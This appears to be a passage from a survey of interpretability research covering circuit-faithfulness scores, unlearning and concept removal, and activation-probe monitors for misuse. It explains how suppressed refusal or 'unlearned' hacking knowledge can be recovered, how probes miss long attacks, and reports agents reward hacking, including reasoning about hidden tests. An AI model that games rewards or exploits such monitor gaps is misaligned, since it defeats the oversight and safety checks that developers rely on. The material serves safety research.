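Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the indirect-object circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the name.

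### Why one circuit gets many scores

Miller and colleagues also rescored the published indirect-object circuit under other reasonable settings. Scores fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every token instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Scores rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. With edges and specific token positions, which best match the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The original researchers might have included different edges if they had seen these scores.

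Scores can differ by much more than this depending on whether a circuit is tested as edges or as whole components. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored their circuits once with only the selected edges intact, and once with every outgoing edge of each selected component intact. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test because it kept many connections that the algorithm had rejected.

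Even the order of the arithmetic matters. A common formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(contrasting)] / [m(full) − m(contrasting)]

where m(contrasting) is the full model's score on the contrasting input. Suppose that score is zero, and on two prompts the full model scores 4 and 0.1 while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that track whether something is alive, divides first. It then picks the smallest circuit that reaches an average of 85%, so a few prompts with tiny denominators could affect the choice.

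Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that such scores are mostly harmless. The extreme values come from prompts on which the full model barely favours either answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. The gap between circuit and model on those prompts tends to be small before the division.

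That explanation does not account for all of the circuits' failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between circuit and model, which involves no such division, and still found ordinary sentences from the original task on which the indirect-object circuit behaves unlike GPT-2 Small. It found similar failures in a published circuit that completes Python documentation.

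### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Scores that change with the settings would do little harm if they still ranked circuits in the right order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They took four published circuits, including the indirect-object one, and ten circuits from small models built to contain a known mechanism. They then made variants of each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit. Every variant was the same size as the original, so no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

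Each circuit got two scores. One was faithfulness, measured by how close its output probabilities came to the full model's on 100 prompts. The other was behaviour on 100 different prompts, usually the share on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. A pair of circuits counted as *misranked* if faithfulness preferred the one with the worse behaviour. The researchers varied the ablation for the faithfulness score, but always used resampling for behaviour. These are the shares of misranked pairs among variants of the four published circuits:

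| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Naming a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task, faithfulness with zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits no better than chance, which would misrank about half of them. The circuits it wrongly scored higher did 25.5 points worse on average.

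However, the mean and zero columns are hard to interpret because the behaviour score uses resampling. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation partly defines the task, a circuit can do well under zero ablation and badly under resampling without either test being wrong. The resampling column avoids this problem, and its errors are fewer and mostly small. Half of them lead to a loss of one percentage point or less, and 333 of 2,879 lead to a loss of at least five.

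Real discovery methods produce circuits that are closer in quality, and faithfulness ranks these less reliably. Geng and colleagues ran four methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits from the same method. On the four language-model tasks, with resampling throughout, the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked ranged from 13.2% (for Edge-SP) to 24.4% (for EAP-IG). The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points. Faithfulness can therefore be used to reject bad circuits, but it is a poor guide for choosing the best of several good ones.

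Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the components that remain, so a circuit's faithfulness score partly reflects how well it handles unusual inputs. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring some of the full model's signals on edges outside the circuits. With some restoration, the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 96 pairs, and restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough in 60. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes may be due to luck, although each repair also had to work on separate prompts.

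Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure is limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model without containing the mechanism the model uses. The experiment shows that choosing a circuit by faithfulness can yield the one with worse behaviour, but not which circuit, if either, contains the model's mechanism.

### New data, new circuit

Discovery can also return a different circuit each time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) trace part of this variation to the model itself. When they measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a typical edge's effect across prompts was about half its average. With the EAP approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

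Méloux and colleagues then reran discovery with EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of each dataset, drawn with replacement. They compared pairs of circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

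Changing the settings altered the circuits more. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, one configuration found a circuit of 28 edges for the year task, and another found one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet they were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. The low overlaps on the indirect-object task are weaker evidence, because the circuits there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and might differ only because none of them captured the task.

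Some of this instability is fixable. Wu and colleagues changed EAP-IG to give more weight to gradients at steps where the activation moves further, and the resulting circuits overlapped as much as the original method's, or more, when they resampled the data. Wording was a harder problem. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can test every template. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuits changed less under paraphrasing, with an overlap of 0.799, than under resampling. The two results may not conflict, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

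Low overlap doesn't always mean that a model uses different mechanisms, either. Bayat Makou and colleagues had models copy sequences of random words and varied only how common the words were. ACDC found different circuits for rare and common words, but a circuit found on one kind worked about as well on the other. The edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two different rules. It is unclear whether the template circuits of Wu and colleagues would also work when swapped in this way. In one case they report, they patched a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but this encouraged singular verbs instead.

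High overlap can mislead as well. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when measured by groups of connections, but much higher when measured by the top ten attention heads. Many heads had tied scores, though, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. A fixed rule can pick the same heads in both models even when those heads score no higher than the ones it leaves out.

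A claim they tested by intervention had stronger support. In a sparse model, they ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for single rules. Accuracy fell on the multi-rule proofs but remained largely intact on the simple ones.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy that works with any discovery algorithm. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if the algorithm includes it in more than a share τ of such runs (with a margin for sampling error), and stays out if the algorithm excludes it that consistently. The method abstains on the other components, which also stay out.

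The theorem covers the components on which the method does not abstain. With 99.9% confidence, the decision on each would be the same for any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one example and

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default for the image models they also tested, the fraction is 1.17 and r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. They report radii of up to 59, but by the formula, a radius that large requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. This only works if the dataset is big enough for the remaining 1% to be useful.

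On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 Small matched the accuracy of an ordinary EAP-IG circuit with 58% fewer edges, or 40% fewer on prompts that differed from the discovery data. Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best setting, so these figures may somewhat overstate the savings.

Anani and colleagues also write that their circuits provably reflect the concept rather than quirks of the dataset, but the theorem proves less than that. Rewording every prompt would usually take far more than r edits, so the guarantee usually wouldn't cover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the ablation or to the discovery algorithm's settings, where Méloux and colleagues found some of the lowest overlaps. A stable circuit can still be wrong, since an algorithm that makes the same mistake on nearly every subsample will have that mistake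 certified. The accuracy figures don't establish that the circuits are correct, because Anani and colleagues obtained them by restricting the model to the circuit's edges, which can distort what the remaining components do.

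## When a circuit or feature is removed, is the behaviour gone?

Researchers usually judge a removal by whether the unwanted behaviour stops on a set of test prompts. But a model can stop showing a behaviour and still keep everything it needs to produce it. This matters most for dangerous knowledge in models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot control what people do with the weights.

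### Ways to remove

The simplest way to remove a circuit or feature is to ablate a head, neuron or SAE latent at run time. The weights stay the same, so the operator, or anyone else with a copy of the model, can switch the ablation off.

Researchers can also edit the weights themselves. If a matrix W writes to the residual stream and d is a direction of length one, the edit is

W' = W − d(dᵀW)

For any input x, the new matrix outputs Wx minus its component along d. Arditi and colleagues used this edit to remove the refusal direction permanently. Some methods have a narrower target. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the model's parameters into simpler parts, finds those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, edits them and puts the parameters back together. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to remove a concept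 persistently.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is applied earlier, to keep a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. Researchers choose directions that represent concepts they don't want the model to rely on, and project them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then can't use those directions to fit the data, so training shouldn't reinforce them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection. Preventative steering has the same purpose but adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it.

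CAFT can fail if the model learns the same concept along another direction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that enough training pressure breaks any intervention of this kind. The team is more hopeful about cases where two solutions fit the data and a modest intervention can determine which one the model learns. It also points out that improving the training data is a competing approach.

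### A classifier that stopped using gender

Removal worked well in an experiment that Marks, Rager and colleagues describe in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, to tell whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels matched gender as well as profession, and the classifier could do equally well by learning either.

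Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding a circuit made of SAE latents. They estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the classifier's performance on the training data, and kept the 67 latents with the largest effects. They then read the texts on which each latent was most active and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

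To see what the classifier had relied on, they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Gender accuracy is how often its answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Because the groups are equal in size, a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The last column shows how accurately it predicts profession in the group where it is least accurate.

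| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

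SHIFT classified profession as accurately as a version that chose its latents using balanced, labelled data, which SHIFT did not use. It also beat the 83.3% accuracy of concept bottleneck probing, an existing method that classifies each text by its similarity to a list of concepts. Removing neurons worked much less well, even when they were chosen using the balanced data. Marks and colleagues gave up on choosing neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them.

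The retraining result is the best evidence that the removal lasted. Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original data, where gender still predicted every label. If the classifier could easily have picked up gender in another way, its accuracy at predicting gender should have risen, but it fell slightly.

SHIFT was tested on an easier problem than most removals, however. The model was tiny, the task had two possible answers, and the researchers could build a test set in which gender did not predict profession. They also only needed the classifier to stop using gender. Pythia-70M may still represent gender in activations that the classifier no longer relies on, which does no harm for this purpose. Deleting knowledge of how to attack a computer network is harder, because that knowledge must not remain elsewhere in the model.

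### Backup routes and self-repair

Language models often have several ways to produce the same output. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the heads that normally copy the indirect object in GPT-2 Small, backup heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in whole layers while studying how models recall facts. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated.

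The effect surprised the researchers because it appeared even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would give the network an obvious reason to develop backups.

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's current top token. This can reduce the effect of an ablation even when no other component takes over. Suppose earlier layers add 6 to the right answer's logit, 4 of which come from one attention layer, and a late MLP cancels half of the total, leaving 3. Without the attention layer, the earlier layers add 2 and the MLP cancels 1, leaving 1. Removing a layer that contributed 4 therefore lowers the final logit by only 2.

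Self-repair makes it hard to find every component that needs removing. A backup may contribute little while the main component works, so a search that ablates one component at a time will rank the backup low. Removing only the main component can then suppress the behaviour on the test prompts but not on others where the backup is stronger.

Individual facts are also spread widely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). That is a tiny share of the roughly 460,000 neurons in such a model, but far too many to find by removing neurons one at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

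Those neurons also have other functions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could therefore damage its knowledge of the Bible. A model that has lost a fact may also give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. When the researchers intervened on the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, 凤凰网 reports, the model replaced Gabriel García Márquez with Jorge Luis Borges.

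### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, completed correctly.

They located each fact by *causal tracing*. Given a prompt about where the Space Needle is, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the MLP outputs that a few neighbouring layers produced on the clean prompt. If the probability recovers, those outputs carry information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

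tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noisy)] / [p(clean) − p(noisy)]

If the probability rose to 0.5, the effect would be about 0.54.

The edits mainly used ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. Each edit's score was how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, edits at a layer should work best on the facts that tracing finds there.

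Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the last layer may account for much of the influence of layer choice. But they report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. The high scores also support their main point, because they show that an edit can override a fact almost anywhere in the network.

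An edit can override a fact without deleting it. If tracing places a fact around layer 18 and an edit at layer 6 changes the answer, the weights that held the original fact may be intact. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact without supplying a new one. Edit success was most closely related to tracing results when the edit imitated tracing, by training the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

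Localisation may still be useful for removal. Causal tracing is only one method among several, and Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether a new answer appeared, not how well the change would survive attempts to reverse it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* compares methods of choosing which components to train, and finds that the choice strongly affects how robust the edit is. A method that finds a good place to change an answer may therefore be poor at finding where the knowledge has to be removed.

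### Behaviour that returns while the features stay suppressed

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether suppressing SAE latents prevents a behaviour entirely or only blocks one way of producing it. They held a chosen set of latents at fixed values and used only the cases where this stopped the behaviour. They then used an optimiser with full access to the model's internals to search for a way to bring the behaviour back while those latents stayed at or near the same values.

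| Behaviour that the latents suppressed | Cases recovered |
|---|---|
| Recognising the category of a text, as measured by a probe | 74.9% on average |
| Answering questions on hazardous biology correctly | 90 of 91 |
| Choosing the indirect object in GPT-2 Small | 37 of 37 |
| Answering harmful requests instead of refusing | 23 of 24 |

In the last test, the researchers had raised latents associated with refusal to make the model decline. The recovered answers were often poor, and only 15 of the 24 resembled what the model would have written originally. An answer could count as recovered simply because it contained no refusal.

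Cui and colleagues also examined how the behaviour recovered in the refusal test. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly, and researchers who edit latents usually add the reconstruction error back to avoid damaging the model. Most of the recovery came through this error, which no latent describes, and little came through the unsuppressed latents, so it is doubtful that suppressing more latents would solve the problem. When Cui and colleagues suppressed a broader set, the behaviour still recovered in 42 of 45 cases.

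These results required an optimiser, so the experiment does not show that ordinary use would undo the suppression. On the biology questions, the optimiser was also aiming at the correct answer, and such a powerful search might have produced a wrong answer just as easily, so the result is weak evidence that the knowledge survived. It is much better evidence that suppressing the latents does not control the model's behaviour, and a safety measure based on them would have to guarantee that control.

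### Unlearning that hides knowledge

*Unlearning* means training or editing a model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge. In a case study in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods used on these models appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

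The detailed figures come from 凤凰网. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous hacking knowledge. In the usual test, the model picks one of four options by letter. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that had lost the knowledge should rank the correct answer first on about a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wording reveals some answers.

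The two tests can disagree because ranking doesn't measure how likely the model is to give any of the answers. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.004, and that of each wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.001. The model will now almost always write something else, but the correct answer is still four times as likely as each wrong one.

Shone and Dunlap also looked inside the models to see how unlearning had lowered the scores, and found two main patterns. In the first, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger. When the model reads such text, something added by unlearning disrupts its computation, but the model works normally on other topics. The methods that look most successful on the usual test follow this pattern. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 research note, described much the same thing for RMU, a widely used method. RMU mostly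 works by filling the residual stream with junk on hazardous topics, which makes the model incoherent, and the note reports restoring most of the lost coherence.

The second pattern appears in models trained with gradient ascent, which makes a model worse at predicting the unwanted text, or with one of three other methods, NPO, SimNPO and TAR. These models seem to compute the answer partway through their layers, as before, and then suppress it shortly before the output.

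In several models, a very small internal change brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place. For two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on between 32% and 47% of questions, and a single change raised this to between 72% and 84%. If these percentages refer to the same questions as the figure of 14 out of 23, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine in which the correct answer did not rank first most of the time. Those models had also kept much of the knowledge, so 14 may be an undercount.

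The case study covers one subject, one set of questions and publicly available models, so it does not show that unlearning always hides knowledge. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure of whether someone could use a model to carry out an attack. But the two kinds of evidence support each other, because the ranking test shows that many models still favour the correct answers and the internal analysis plausibly explains why they no longer choose them.

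### Why a low score cannot settle it

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to understand the question, recall the relevant fact, match it to one of the options and output the right letter. Unlearning can lower the score by breaking any of these steps. On 100 questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that has lost the relevant knowledge and guesses will get about 25 right, while one that still has the knowledge but always outputs "A" will get exactly 25.

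Asking in a different way can sometimes distinguish information a model has lost from information it still holds but doesn't reveal in standard tests. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts indicated otherwise. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

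A more demanding test is whether someone with access to the weights can restore the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of further training by an adversary. Such a test has to rule out the possibility that the training taught the model the answers again. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this by testing the model on facts that were not supplied during recovery and could not be deduced from those that were. A model that had lost these facts could only have guessed, but 凤凰网 reports that accuracy on them returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

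All these checks are much better at showing that a model still contains a fact than at proving the fact is gone, because a failed attempt to recover it may only mean that the search was too weak. Internal analysis can help by showing what unlearning changed. If it finds a disruption that appears only on hazardous text, or an answer that forms and then disappears, that is a reason to think the knowledge remains, even if nobody has yet recovered it. Finding neither is less informative, since the analysis may have missed the relevant components.

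Successful removal also has to leave the rest of the model working. One study summarised by MATS, a research training programme, used several SAE latents at once to unlearn different topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of the unlearning method RMU. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers.

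*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that trained models are not organised in a way that lets anyone cut out a capability cleanly, so dangerous material should be kept out of the training data instead. Filtering avoids having to decide whether the knowledge is gone, provided the filter catches the material and the model cannot work out the knowledge from what remains. But it also withholds the knowledge from people with good reasons to use it, such as those who fix security flaws or develop vaccines.

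Hiding knowledge can be enough when the developer controls the weights and users can only send text, as long as prompts cannot bring the knowledge back. A developer may even want the knowledge hidden rather than removed. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio that aims to limit access to dual-use knowledge while still letting trusted users have it. Once the weights are public, however, anyone can try to recover the hidden knowledge, and a low score on the usual test gives little indication of how hard that would be.

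## How does an activation monitor work, and what does its score leave out?

A developer who cannot be sure that a model has lost a capability can still run an activation monitor to watch for use of that capability. This is difficult because nearly all the traffic a monitor scores is harmless, and because its training examples may differ from real traffic.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

Anthropic and Google both run activation monitors against misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's probes that detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

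Building a monitor starts with labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary traffic, attack requests that security experts had labelled, and harmless questions that look like attack requests, such as how a famous data breach happened. Without those harmless questions, a probe could score well just by detecting that a prompt is about security.

The designer then chooses which layers to read. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. Their probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set, and it missed more when it read fewer layers.

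A linear probe gives a score for each token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole text, so it has to combine the scores. Researchers call this step *pooling*. The simplest method uses only the last token and relies on the model's own attention to have carried the relevant information there. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations:

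score = Σₜ αₜ (v·hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

Training sets both the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and the vector v, which determines what each token contributes. Max pooling keeps only the highest score.

The choice between the mean and the maximum token score matters most for long texts. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every harmless token scores −1. In a 20-token prompt the mean is 2, so a threshold of zero catches the request. In a 1,000-token prompt the mean is −0.94, and the same request goes undetected. The maximum is 5 in both cases, but max pooling is also more likely to flag a long harmless text by mistake, because more tokens mean more chances of a stray high score.

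Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly source code. In the table, the mean-pooled probe is linear, and the others first pass each activation through a small neural network.

| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
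| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

They chose the windowed probe for further work. Training on long prompts did about as well, but cost 22 times as much.

Cunningham and colleagues had a different problem with tokens. Their monitor has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening and then diverge, one turning harmful and the other not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, because the same text appears under both labels. They therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the training loss at each position t by

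wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where z is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so it can treat the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty.

The last choice is the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set to minimise a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Different weights would have given a different threshold, and so different error rates from the same probe.

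### Why probes are cheap

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a weighted sum of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

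A probe can therefore score everything and pass only suspicious cases to a classifier that needs more compute, an arrangement called a *cascade*. In Anthropic's version, a probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe alone clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the higher one, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

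Averaging a probe's score with that of a much larger classifier can improve on the classifier alone while adding little compute. Averaging helps most when the two make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less with each other than the scores of two separate classifiers did. A cascade runs the larger classifier only on inputs that the probe flags, so it misses any attack that the probe scores as harmless.

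Cunningham and colleagues tested their cascade in a shadow deployment, which scores requests without acting on them, using a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so it would have allowed about 99% of escalated cases. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of their earlier cascade, which had no probe.

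The evidence that the newer system is also safer is weaker. Red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. Those rates are too close, and the counts too small, to rank the two systems. The earlier cascade refused 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the newer system.

Anthropic still uses this design, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. The probe's verdict and a trained language model then together determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less. At Google, findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini.

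### A million requests

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the other 999,900 requests). Its *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% reduces the false alarms to about 100 and raises precision to 47%.

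AUROC can hide this problem because it averages the monitor's catch rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, while an operator can usually tolerate only rates near the bottom of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at rates of 1% or more would have an AUROC of 0.99, but its precision on the million requests above could never exceed 1%.

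Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless test cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

In a cascade, the probe escalates requests for further checking instead of refusing them, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If 100 in every million real requests were harmful, a system that refused 0.05% of requests would refuse 500 per million, and at least 400 of those would be harmless. Developers sometimes accept such errors deliberately. In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests that it would prefer to allow but blocks out of caution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

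For agents, a monitor's results also depend on whether each step or each whole task counts as one case. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate on each step would raise a false alarm in about 63% of harmless 100-step tasks if its errors were independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes auditing such choices before treating an offline score as evidence that an alarm works. It cites a critic, a model that judges an agent's progress, which had an AUROC of 0.94 but could still lower the agent's success rate when it intervened.

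Some of the behaviors that monitors look for are common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score on a task without doing what its developers wanted. It reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks for agents. At a prevalence of 50%, a monitor with the same 90% catch rate and 1% false-positive rate as before would have a precision of 99%.

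That prevalence depends on a fairly broad definition of hacking. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when told to work it out, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, and not everyone would call those last two hacking.

Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the mean difference between simple synthetic code examples, then checked which internet texts activated it most. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts support Goodfire's view that the direction tracks the idea of gaming a measure. But both are about cheating, so a high score may mean only that an agent is reading about cheating or discussing it. Goodfire also reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and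 catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. It hopes to use the probes to pause training runs and find faulty tasks.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as classifiers

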